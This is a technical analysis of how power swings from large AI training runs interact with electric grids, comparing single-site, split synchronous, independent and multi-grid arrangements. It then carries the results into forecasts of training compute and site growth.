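The delay matters more for fast fluctuations. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, 2026) gives 0.1 to 1 Hz and 5 to 59 Hz as the bands in which AI training may cause oscillations. At 10 Hz, a 24-millisecond delay puts two swings 86 degrees out of phase, so together they reach only 73% of their full sum. At about 21 Hz they cancel. This reduction is of limited benefit because fast fluctuations mainly threaten turbine shafts and converters near each site, and the other sites hardly affect this equipment.

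Splitting the load makes it easier to meet a limit on voltage fluctuation at each connection point, such as Dominion Energy's. Chaudhary, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Load Correlation in AI Data-Center-Dominated Power Systems*, calculate the voltage change at one site by adding up the power changes at all sites, each weighted by the network impedance linking it to that site. This weight is small for distant sites, so the voltage at each site responds mostly to changes in its own 400 MW load.

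Splitting also multiplies any allowance that applies per site. ATC would let one campus vary by 25 MW, so five sites could vary in phase by a total of 125 MW. The developer therefore needs less storage, and the saving is larger for ramp limits. At 20 MW per minute, a complete stop takes 10,400 MWh of storage at one 5 GW site but only about 2,100 MWh in total across five 1 GW sites. The grid, however, has to absorb five times the variation. To prevent this, an operator has to treat the five sites as one load.

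Control room operators could miss that the sites' loads are moving together, because their alarms usually check each substation separately. In *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) propose an index of how much of the variation at several substations follows one common pattern. For five equally weighted sites, it ranges from 0.2 when they vary independently to 1 when they move together. They tested it on a simulated grid with three AI sites. The index uses one power reading per second, which is barely enough to capture a two-second cycle.

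The length of a step can also bring the run's power swings close to a grid's natural frequencies. NERC's *Eastern Interconnection Oscillation Disturbance* (2019) gives the dominant ranges as 0.16–0.33 Hz in the Eastern Interconnection, 0.24–0.42 Hz in the western grid and 0.6–0.75 Hz in Texas. The reference cycle's basic frequency of 0.5 Hz is outside all three. The five-site run on dedicated fibre has 5.7-second steps and a 280-millisecond exchange, so it would repeat at about 0.17 Hz, inside the Eastern range.

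Even if the chips paused only for that exchange, the combined component would be about 370 MW from peak to trough. In 2019, the faulty Florida plant's output swung by about 200 MW at 0.25 Hz, and NERC reports power swings of about 50 MW as far away as New England. Long steps make the fibre affordable, but on the Eastern Interconnection they would also make it more important to keep the chips computing during the exchange.

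### Independent sites

If the sites are independent learners, which train without waiting for one another, their cycles can start at random times. Suppose one campus would have a component of amplitude A at some frequency. Each of M equal sites then has amplitude A/M. With random phases, the cross terms average to zero, so the mean square of the total is M × (A/M)², and its typical size is

A / √M.

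The 5 GW successor has a component of 1,273 MW at 0.5 Hz. Splitting it evenly among four sites gives 318 MW at each. The four components still add up to 1,273 MW if they are in phase, but typically to 637 MW if their phases are random. With five sites, the typical total for random phases is 569 MW.

This rule applies to each frequency component, but the peak-to-trough swing shrinks less. If four sites have equal step times and random offsets, and each pauses for half the cycle, there is an even chance that all four are at full power at some moment in each cycle and all pausing half a cycle later. In that case, total demand still swings across the full 2,000 MW range, although it stays at the extremes only briefly.

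Random phases don't last either, because the sites' step times differ slightly. Two sites with step times T₁ and T₂ come back into phase after

T₁ × T₂ / (T₂ − T₁).

For steps of 2.00 and 2.02 seconds, the sites align every 202 seconds. The combined component is above 90% of its maximum for 58 of those seconds, which is ample time for a resonance to build up. If the steps differ by only two milliseconds, the sites align every 33 minutes but stay aligned for nearly ten minutes.

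Four sites with unrelated step times exceed 90% of the maximum about 2.5% of the time, or 36 minutes a day, and five sites do so less than 1% of the time. An operator who has to keep the grid stable at every moment therefore can't plan for the typical swing alone.

Partial synchronization also reduces the benefit. Chaudhary, Abdelkader and colleagues find that the combined variation of N equal sites is √(N × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]) times that of one site when every pair of sites has correlation ρ. With five sites and a correlation of 0.4, the combined variation is 72% of what it would be if the sites were fully synchronized, compared with 45% if they were independent.

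The group also simulated three data centres of 200 to 250 MW with that correlation on a standard 39-bus test grid. Frequency varied by up to 0.3 Hz from peak to trough, although each site had a battery that could match its full load. The published results cover only the correlated case, so they don't show how much of the variation the correlation caused.

#### Algorithms that keep the sites in step

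Sites that synchronize rarely aren't always independent. In plain DiLoCo, all sites wait for the merged model and then start the next round together. With rounds of 30 two-second steps and step times that differ by 0.1%, two sites drift apart by only 11 degrees before they restart in phase, so the effect on the grid is almost the same as with synchronous training.

The sites also pause together during the exchange. With rounds of 100 steps and links of 29 terabits per second, the five-site run would stop computing for about 28 seconds at a time. At the reference power levels, demand would drop by 2,000 MW until the exchange ended. Streaming DiLoCo can overlap the exchange with computation, but only Decoupled DiLoCo lets the sites fall out of step freely.

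Independent jobs might still synchronize through equipment they share. Le Roux Tardif (2026), in *Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?*, finds that grid frequency can't cause this, because the chips' clocks don't follow it. A shared power cap can, because it slows every job when total demand is high. A cap that acts quickly tends to push the jobs' peaks apart, but one that acts more than half a cycle late can pull them together. Le Roux Tardif tested this theory only in simulation, and it applies to jobs on one campus, not to distant sites with separate caps.

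Five independent learners on one campus could also reduce the combined component to about 569 MW, without long-distance fibre. Separate sites have the added advantage that each connection point carries only its own share, but each site's power draw still swings by 400 MW with its own inner steps.

### Staggering the sites

A scheduler could try to keep the phases apart deliberately. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) proposes delaying the start of training jobs by a few seconds so that their peaks don't coincide. If the pause fills half the cycle, four equal sites that start a quarter of a cycle apart have a flat total. This can work for independent learners but not for a synchronous run, whose sites have to compute at the same time. The scheduler would have to keep correcting the offsets, because a site whose steps are two milliseconds longer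 drifts by a quarter of a cycle in about eight minutes.

Even when the sites' combined load is constant, it can still excite the grid if power flows back and forth between them. The two ends of an inter-area mode swing against each other, so loads at opposite ends partly cancel each other's effect on the mode when they rise and fall together, and reinforce it when they alternate.

Krajacic and colleagues calculate the combined effect of two sites at a given point on the grid. If one alone would cause an oscillation of size B₁ there and the other B₂, with a phase difference of Δφ between them, the total is

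B = √(B₁² + B₂² + 2 × B₁ × B₂ × cos Δφ).

The phase difference depends on the timing of the loads and their positions on the grid. The group tested this in simulations of its five-area grid, with swings of only 10 MW at each site. The voltage oscillation was roughly double the one-site level when two neighbouring sites swung in phase, but only about 3% of that level when they alternated.

When the second site was in another area, the result depended on the area. In one case, the two sites' effects were 152 degrees apart even though their loads moved together, and the oscillation was smaller than with one site. In another, the effects were 57 degrees apart and the oscillation was larger than with one site. By the formula, alternating the loads in the first case would reduce the phase difference to 28 degrees and, if both sites had equal influence, make the oscillation nearly twice as large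 as with one site. A schedule that works for neighbouring sites can therefore make the oscillation worse for distant ones.

### Location relative to a mode

Measurements from real grids confirm that location matters, although the oscillations did not come from data centres. In November 2005, a 20 MW oscillation in Alberta caused 200 MW swings on the lines between California and Oregon. *Analysis of November 29, 2005 Western American Oscillation Event* attributes the amplification to the oscillation's frequency and location, since the mode itself was well damped. A presentation from the North American SynchroPhasor Initiative (NASPI, 2016) places the source near one end of the mode. NASPI (2017) describes another case, in which an oscillation of 6 MW near its source in Nevada reached 40 MW on the same lines.

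A source in Georgia in 2016 had a much milder effect. According to NASPI (2018), it oscillated at 0.7 Hz, close to a 0.67 Hz mode, but was not in a sensitive location for that mode. The mode was also well damped, so location may not fully explain the difference.

Spreading a run over a large grid can expose it to more modes. WECC's *Modes of Inter-Area Power Oscillations in the Western Interconnection* (2021) maps several in the western grid. Equipment in Alberta can influence one at 0.20–0.30 Hz, equipment in the Colorado area one at 0.35–0.45 Hz, and equipment in Montana one at 0.70–0.90 Hz. A fourth, also at 0.35–0.45 Hz, responds to equipment in many places, and Trudnowski (2026), in *Thirty Years after 1996*, calls it the most widespread and troublesome in the system. A fifth, at 0.50–0.72 Hz, centres on British Columbia, and its range starts at the reference cycle's basic frequency.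 Nobody has yet established where equipment can influence this mode.

The simulations in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* show that spreading data centres out can make grid oscillations worse. Ko and Zhu placed seven independent 1 GW data centres on a model of the western grid, first in one zone and then scattered. The scattered layout produced stronger oscillations near 0.5, 0.8 and 1.2 Hz, the opposite of what they expected.

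However, the zone for the concentrated layout was chosen to avoid places strongly involved in the model's unstable modes, while some of the scattered sites were close to such places. The comparison is therefore good evidence that a bad location can outweigh the benefit of spreading, but it doesn't show that spreading is harmful in general. Concentration also had a drawback in one run, where voltage at one point fell to 84% of its nominal value and the simulation stopped.

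In Ko and Zhu's model, combining the same 7 GW into three larger data centres made the oscillations stronger, as the √M rule predicts for independent loads. Narrowing the range of load frequencies from 0.5–1.5 Hz to 0.95–1.05 Hz, close to one of the model's unstable modes, also made them stronger. Five identical sites training the same AI model would have nearly the same step time, so the spread of their load frequencies would be closer to the narrow range than the wide one.

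### Sites on different grids

The continental United States has three large synchronous grids: Eastern, Western and Texas. Direct-current links can carry power between them without tying their frequencies together. A power swing at a training site in Texas therefore doesn't disturb generators on the Eastern grid, even if the training run keeps that site exactly synchronized with one in the East.

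With two sites in the East, two in the West and one in Texas, the swings would be 800, 800 and 400 MW. Frequency on the Texas-sized grid would move by 0.05 Hz instead of 0.25 Hz. Five equal sites on three grids can't bring the largest swing below 800 MW, because at least one grid has to host two of them.

Whether sites share a grid matters more than how far apart they are. Two sites a few hundred kilometres apart on either side of the Texas grid boundary disturb separate grids, while sites in Florida and New England disturb the same one. Epoch AI's 10 GW ring is in the eastern United States, so its 23 sites would probably all disturb the same grid.

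### Load loss

Distance helps more against sudden load loss, because a voltage sag is shallower further from the fault. One power-supply design in conference slides published by NERC (2026) draws on its battery when voltage falls below half its normal level. It returns to the grid quickly if the sag lasts no more than 1.5 seconds, or no more than a quarter of a second if voltage is below 15% of normal. After a longer sag, it waits for one second of stable voltage, then by default takes ten seconds to restore its draw from the grid.

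Neighbouring sites with similar settings therefore tend to disconnect at the same time. The load losses in Northern Virginia fit this pattern, and *A New Threat to Power Grids* (The Wall Street Journal, 2026) reports that each incident there involved Dominion Energy's lines. *Reliability Issues Observed with Large Loads* (Yazdanpanah, 2025) lists partial disconnections in several pockets of Far West Texas.

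If the five sites are hundreds of kilometres apart, one fault should disconnect at most one of them, a loss of 1,000 MW, which is well below ERCOT's 3,200 MW limit. But because the limit applies to all vulnerable load in an area, the developer also has to keep each site away from other companies' data centres.

In a synchronous run, if a fault stops the servers at one site, the other four will also stall at their next exchange over the fibre network. Each could then stay at 600 MW instead of returning to 1,000 MW, which would remove up to another 1,600 MW of demand. The total loss of 2,600 MW is still below ERCOT's limit, but it is more than half of what a single campus could lose. A failure of the fibre network could stall all five sites and remove 2,000 MW without any fault on the grid.

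Backup batteries prevent the first kind of stall if they keep the servers and network equipment running. Independent learners can continue without the missing site, and fault-tolerant synchronous training can resume without it after a shorter pause. Mughees and colleagues add that when protection systems disconnect load at the same time, the sudden change can itself excite inter-area modes.

### The four arrangements compared

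The table applies these results to the 5 GW successor without smoothing or ride-through, assuming distant sites don't drop out on the same fault. The grid-wide figures are for the 0.5 Hz component, measured from the mean, on the most affected grid. All the megawatt figures are calculations (C). S means simulations support the mechanism, and M means measurements do, in both cases with smaller loads or other kinds of equipment.

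| Arrangement | Local swing, peak to trough | Grid-wide component | Load loss from one fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site | 2,000 MW (C) | 1,273 MW (C, S, M) | Up to 5,000 MW (C, M) |
| Five synchronous sites, one grid | 400 MW each (C) | About 1,273 MW (C, S) | 1,000 MW, or up to 2,600 MW if the others stall (C) |
| Five independent sites, one grid | 400 MW each (C) | Typically 569 MW, at times close to 1,273 MW (C, S) | 1,000 MW (C) |
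| Five synchronous sites, three grids | 400 MW each (C) | 509 MW (C) | 1,000 MW, or up to 1,400 MW on the same grid if the others stall (C) |

The local swing is 16 times ATC's limit in all three split arrangements, so each site would still need its own smoothing equipment there.

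## Carrying the result into forecasts of training compute

Forecasts of training compute, the total computation used to train a model, depend partly on how fast developers can enlarge their sites. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Epoch measures capacity in H100 equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would do the same work.

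| Date | Largest site | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google Papillion | 80,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| October 2025 | Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 |
| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 |
| July 2026 (projected) | Colossus 2 | 1.1 million |
| October 2027 (projected) | Goodnight, for Google DeepMind | 2.0 million |
| November 2027 (projected) | QTS Cedar Rapids | 3.5 million |
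| January 2028 (projected) | Meta Hyperion | 3.7 million |

Ranking sites by power gives a different order because newer chips do more computing per watt. In Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest operating site in November 2026 is New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic. Its computing hardware can draw about 1,037 MW, compared with 946 MW at Colossus 2 and 824 MW at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. About 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. With cooling and other overhead, which Epoch AI puts at up to 20% for Amazon's sites, New Carlisle could draw about 1,240 MW from the grid. A site as large as the 1 GW reference cluster therefore already exists, though its owner need not use all of it for one training run.

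Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin is the largest on Epoch AI's list of planned sites, with 2,263 MW of computing hardware by the second quarter of 2028. With the same overhead, it would draw about 2,700 MW, a little over half the power of the 5 GW successor.

These plans are slightly behind the trend. Seven-month doublings would bring the record to about 5.2 million H100 equivalents in January 2028, and Hyperion's 3.7 million is about three and a half months behind that pace. The gap is weak evidence of a slowdown, because Epoch AI includes a planned site only once construction has started, and developers can still expand sites before then.

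### Training runs that already span several data centres

*Gemini* (2023) reports that Google trained Gemini Ultra synchronously on chips in several data centres. Google split the model across the chips within each large block and exchanged gradients between blocks. It said it combined data centres because of the run's scale, and it found its network fast enough for this. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the same approach for a later generation, with blocks of 8,960 chips.

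Google hasn't published the distances. Epoch AI suspects that the chips for Gemini 2.5 were in two to four neighbouring buildings, perhaps on one campus, and estimates that they drew 20 to 200 MW, most likely about 40. Buildings this close together would count as a single site for the grid. A 40% swing at 40 MW is only 16 MW, so grid stability is unlikely to have forced Google to divide the run.

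EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a report by the US power industry's research institute and Epoch AI, puts the demonstrated range for synchronizing data centres at 15 to 50 miles (24 to 80 km). NVIDIA's test between Chicago and Ashburn covered a much longer distance, but it was an experiment and did not produce a new frontier model.

OpenAI used several clusters for GPT-4.5. Its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, said that the necessary compute "was not available as part of one cluster" (quoted in Lockwood, *GPT 4.5*), which describes a shortage of chips in one place. In the remarks Lockwood quotes, Tootoonchian does not mention the grid or say how far apart the clusters were.

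Microsoft has gone furthest in connecting distant sites. Its Fairwater data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta are roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says the company built so far away because of the availability of land and power. It also says the dedicated fibre network lets sites in different states work on one training job, but gives no results from a completed run. Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, said that developers need to be able to train across regions, and that others hadn't run into this problem because they hadn't reached Microsoft's current scale.

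Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) gives the power and space limits of a single facility as the reason for the network. The company handles power swings separately, at the site itself, using filler computation, power thresholds enforced by the GPUs, and energy storage.

Linking these two sites would do little for the grid as a whole, because both are on the Eastern Interconnection and their power draw would rise and fall together during a synchronous run. Microsoft is building them in Wisconsin and Georgia, where ATC and Southern Company have some of the strictest published limits on power swings. Microsoft's own connection agreements may have different terms, but strict local rules evidently didn't stop it from building there.

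*Google Explores Distributed AI Training* (Miller, 2026) describes Google's newer work on Decoupled DiLoCo instead as a way to use idle capacity across the company's data centres. Miller expects this to supplement the largest clusters, because the most tightly coupled training still needs purpose-built sites.

### The case for splitting and the case against

Most of Epoch AI's reasons for splitting a training run across sites concern power supply. Many existing power plants have spare capacity, and Epoch AI cites an estimate by Norris and colleagues that the US grid could take 76 GW of new data-centre load if the sites cut their power use for 22 hours a year. Utilities are reluctant to build lines and plants for a single huge customer that might go bankrupt. Requests to connect more than 200 MW take over 55 months to process, and even the highest-capacity US transmission corridors carry only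 6 to 7 GW over long distances. A developer can also extend a network of sites beyond the original plan.

Grid stability is the fourth of the six reasons on the list. Epoch AI cites the size of the load and uncertainty about how it will behave once a site moves from training to other work. It gives the Spanish blackout of April 2025 as its example of what can go wrong. According to Ontiveros and colleagues, that blackout began when 2.2 GW of generation tripped, so it shows how a grid can collapse but provides little evidence about data centres.

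According to Epoch AI, splitting training across sites adds links that can fail, complicates scheduling and checkpointing, and requires several sets of permits and skilled workers in several places. A single campus is also safer if training methods change, because a new algorithm might need much more communication than distant sites can support.

Epoch AI therefore expects developers to secure the largest sites they can and to split runs only when they must. It predicts single sites of up to about a gigawatt, and networks of sites for runs above 10 GW. The 5 GW successor falls between these two ranges. Construction since then favours single sites, as New Carlisle has passed a gigawatt and several larger campuses are being built. The developer Crusoe has said that its 1.8 GW campus in Wyoming could grow to 10 GW.

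### The claim that power swings are a bottleneck

Engineers who study the swings describe them as more urgent. Jensen and colleagues call the danger to the grid "a major impediment to building new datacenters" and write that some projects have been denied because of it. They cite a 100 MW gas-powered campus in North Carolina, apparently the one the town of Tarboro rejected. Bisnow's *Apex Data Center Scrapped* lists Tarboro's decision among projects that met local opposition, which in that state has centred on power and water use and the loss of homes and businesses. The article gives little support to the claim that instability stopped the project.

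*From Barrier to Bridge* argues more broadly that data centres and the grid have each become a bottleneck for the other. A 10 GW campus would equal 6% of peak demand in PJM's region, 12% in Texas and 39% in New England. The 5 GW successor would account for half those shares. These figures show why location matters, but they measure the size of the load, not its variation, so they are as relevant to supply as to stability.

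The best evidence of real harm is damage to the developers' own equipment. In *AI’s volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*, written for Bloomberg, Malik (2026) drew on interviews with more than three dozen power experts, who described cracked turbines, broken engine cranks, and batteries that needed replacing within months or weeks. One person involved in financing data centres said that some were running closer to 80% of the time, although their owners had assumed they would run around the clock. Malik also reports that many new sites have too little smoothing equipment because their developers were in a hurry.

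Choukse and colleagues write that developers have to stabilize the power of training jobs "to continue scaling AI training workloads safely", which is compatible with Epoch AI's view. Both Choukse's group and Jensen's propose solving the problem with equipment or software at the site, which doesn't require splitting the run. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes another example, filler software that the operators of a region-scale training cluster switch on with a single setting.

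### How forecasts treat power

Epoch AI and EPRI forecast that the largest training run in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 GW. They start from the growth of training compute and allow for two trends that reduce the power it needs. More efficient hardware does more computing per watt, and longer runs spread the computing over more time. In yearly growth factors,

power = compute / (efficiency × duration).

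Training compute has grown 4- to 5-fold a year. EPRI assumes that each year efficiency improves by 33–52% and runs become 10–20% longer. At mid-range values of 4.2-fold growth in compute, a 40% gain in efficiency and 15% longer runs, power grows 2.6-fold a year, within the published range of 2.2 to 2.9. The largest runs drew 100 to 150 MW in 2025, and EPRI expects them to reach 1 to 2 GW by 2028.

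Run length matters in this calculation because many runs already exceed 100 days. A developer who can't extend a run much further has to use more chips at once to increase compute, which raises the run's power demand. Epoch AI acknowledges that the developer might instead settle for less compute.

The forecast extrapolates demand without modelling power supply in detail, and its formula has no term for grid stability. An earlier forecast by Epoch AI, from 2024, did estimate supply. It put the largest single campus in 2030 at 2 to 5 GW and a distributed run at 2 to 45 GW. Its central figure for the distributed run was about 8 GW, which assumes that the United States has 30 GW of AI data centres, that the leading company controls a third of that capacity, and that 80% of the company's share is available for one run. The range for a distributed run extends much higher because it can draw on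 power in several regions.

### A delay, an added cost or a ceiling

A stability limit could change such a forecast in three ways: by delaying sites, by making them more expensive or by capping their size. The effects are easiest to compare on the trend for the largest site. If its capacity is C₀ today, then after t months it is

C = C₀ × 2^(t/7).

A single delay of d months shifts the whole curve to the right, so capacity on any date is 2^(−d/7) times what it would have been. For a six-month delay, this is 55%, a loss of almost one doubling. Capacity still doubles every seven months afterwards, so it stays six months behind.

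Repeated delays are worse than a single one. If every doubling took one month longer, capacity would grow 64-fold in four years instead of 116-fold. This would happen only if each new generation of sites ran into a new stability problem that developers couldn't prepare for while building the previous generation.

The clearest example of an actual delay is a 2.67 GW campus in West Texas. Its developer told Malik that power delivery would begin in 2028 instead of 2027, to allow extra time for engineering to reach the 99.999% reliability that Microsoft required. No grid operator had refused the connection. A full-year delay would set that site back by 1.7 doublings, but it need not delay the record for the largest site, since another developer may set it.

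Stability work delays a site only if it takes longer than everything else on the schedule. The Texas stability study begins at least five months before a site first draws power, but the developer can build in the meantime. Even a late site may not delay a training run. If the largest planned campus has about twice the capacity that the largest run needs, as Epoch AI expects, it could open one doubling time, or seven months, late without delaying that run.

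An added cost has a much smaller effect. If smoothing raises the price of a site by a share c, a developer with a fixed budget gets 1/(1 + c) of the capacity. That is equivalent to a delay of

7 × log₂(1 + c) months.

The most expensive battery option for the 5 GW successor costs 3.6% as much as the data centre, which is equivalent to a delay of 11 days. If cheaper smoothing failed and the site could run only 80% of the time, the loss would be equivalent to 2.3 months of growth. A developer therefore has a strong reason to buy the better equipment even if the grid operator doesn't require it.

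A ceiling on a site's power is the most serious possibility because it changes the growth rate. A site's power grows more slowly than its computing capacity because efficiency improves. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, 3.3-fold annual growth in computing capacity requires 2.3-fold annual growth in power, which means power doubles about every ten months. At that rate, the largest site would grow from New Carlisle's 1,240 MW in November 2026 to 5 GW in the summer of 2028. Announced plans are slower, and Fairwater Wisconsin would have about 2.7 GW by then.

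If a utility capped sites at 5 GW, the largest site's computing capacity would grow only as fast as chip efficiency, by 40% a year. Two years later, capacity would be 18% of the trend value, and the gap would keep widening.

| Effect on the largest site | Capacity relative to trend | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing adds 3.6% to cost | 97% | 11 days |
| Site runs 80% of the time | 80% | 2.3 months |
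| One delay of six months | 55% | 6 months |
| One delay of twelve months | 30% | 12 months |
| Power capped, two years later | 18% | 17 months and growing |

A developer who can split the run would escape most of the last effect. Two years after the cap took effect, a run on the old trend would need five or six sites at the maximum size. If linking them made each training step 5% longer, the loss would equal about two weeks of growth. This works as long as the cap applies to each site separately. A limit on the combined swing in load across a whole grid would still constrain five synchronous sites on that grid, and the developer would have to smooth their load or place some of them on another grid.

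None of the Texas rules described earlier sets a maximum size for a site that rides through faults and has enough separate connections. Forecasters can therefore treat a size limit as a risk to watch for and put more weight on delay. A six-month delay would lower the 2030 forecast from 4–16 GW to about 2.7–9.4 GW. That is a substantial change, but the original range already spans a factor of four.

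### Only the synchronous share swings

All these cases assume that a site's whole load comes from one synchronous job, but a site may also run experiments, generate data and answer users' requests. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* links large swings to times when a large majority of the GPUs serve a single pretraining job. If a share s of the site's power goes to such a job and the rest stays steady, the swing is s times its full size.

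| Share in one synchronous job | 1 GW site | 5 GW site |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 400 MW | 2,000 MW |
| 80% | 320 MW | 1,600 MW |
| One third | 133 MW | 667 MW |
| 10% | 40 MW | 200 MW |

Epoch AI estimates that AI power demand divides roughly equally among training, experiments and inference (running trained models). A site with that mix and one large training run would have about a third of the power swing it would have if the whole site trained one model. On the trend above, site power triples in about 15 months, so the swing would reach any given size about 15 months later.

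But a utility can't rely on that average. Companies can give most of their capacity to training when a large run begins, which is why Epoch AI used 80% in its 2024 forecast. To meet ATC's 25 MW limit without smoothing, the 5 GW site would have to keep its synchronous share at or below 1.25% at all times. A falling share therefore means a large site needs less smoothing equipment, but it still needs some.

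Changes in training are pushing the share down. In reinforcement learning, many copies of a model attempt tasks, a grading system scores the attempts, and the developer updates the model to make successful behaviour more likely. The copies can work independently and need only updated parameters from time to time. Epoch AI expects much of the compute in a 10 GW cluster to go to these attempts and to generating synthetic data. Both are easier to spread across sites than pretraining, the initial training on large bodies of data.

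OpenAI made a shift of this kind with GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won’t* says that OpenAI prioritized post-training, the stages after pretraining, because extra compute brought better returns there. A smaller synchronous share doesn't necessarily mean a smaller synchronous job, though. If the power of the largest run grows 2.5-fold a year, the synchronous share would have to fall by more than 60% a year for the synchronous part to shrink.

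Reinforcement learning could also create a slower swing in power draw. If the same chips first generate attempts and then all switch to updating the model, their power draw changes together at each switch. A developer can avoid this by giving the two tasks to separate groups of chips that work at the same time.

Experts disagree about how much inference's power demand fluctuates, partly because they have different timescales in mind. Uptime Institute's *UII Update 515* (2026) holds that inference doesn't produce the repeated fluctuations of training. One possible reason, from Krajacic and colleagues, is that inference may run on smaller groups of synchronized servers. Epoch AI, however, writes that inference and research loads fluctuate far more than training. That is plausible over hours and days, as users come and go, but power stations can follow such slow changes.

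Large models may weaken the distinction between training and inference. Ontiveros and colleagues note that a GPU runs at full power while it reads a user's request but often below half power while it writes the answer. They expect inference to depend increasingly on large groups of connected chips, which would make its power swings worse, though still not as bad as those of training.

The synchronous share matters only for repeated swings. A voltage sag can disconnect a site whatever its chips are doing, so a forecaster who uses the synchronous share to discount the risk from swings shouldn't apply the same discount to the risk of load loss.

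### Power supply, chips and finance as rival limits

In its 2024 forecast, Epoch AI compared several limits on the largest possible training run in 2030. It measured each in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computation. Continuing the trend would require about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

| Limit | Largest run in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Power at one campus, 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
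| Power across sites, 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP |
| Delays within the computation | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP |

Epoch AI concluded that power would limit training compute first, followed by chips. Newer evidence supports the conclusion about power. SemiAnalysis estimates in *US Grid Constraints Towards 40GW* that the United States adds barely 15 GW a year of capacity that grid operators can count on at peak demand. It expects peak demand plus required reserves to exceed available capacity by 2027. A single 5 GW campus would need a third of a year's additions, even if its load were steady.

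Chip production limits the industry's total more than it limits the size of any one site. Epoch AI estimated that 20 million to 400 million H100 equivalents would be available for training in 2030, and even the low figure is more than five times Hyperion's planned capacity. A developer's share of that total still affects how soon it can fill a 5 GW site.

Finance could start to limit training runs at about the same scale as power. *From Barrier to Bridge* puts the combined 2026 investment plans of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at $600 billion to $700 billion. The 5 GW successor, at $220 billion, would take about a third of that. At the same price per gigawatt, a 16 GW run would need data centres costing about $700 billion.
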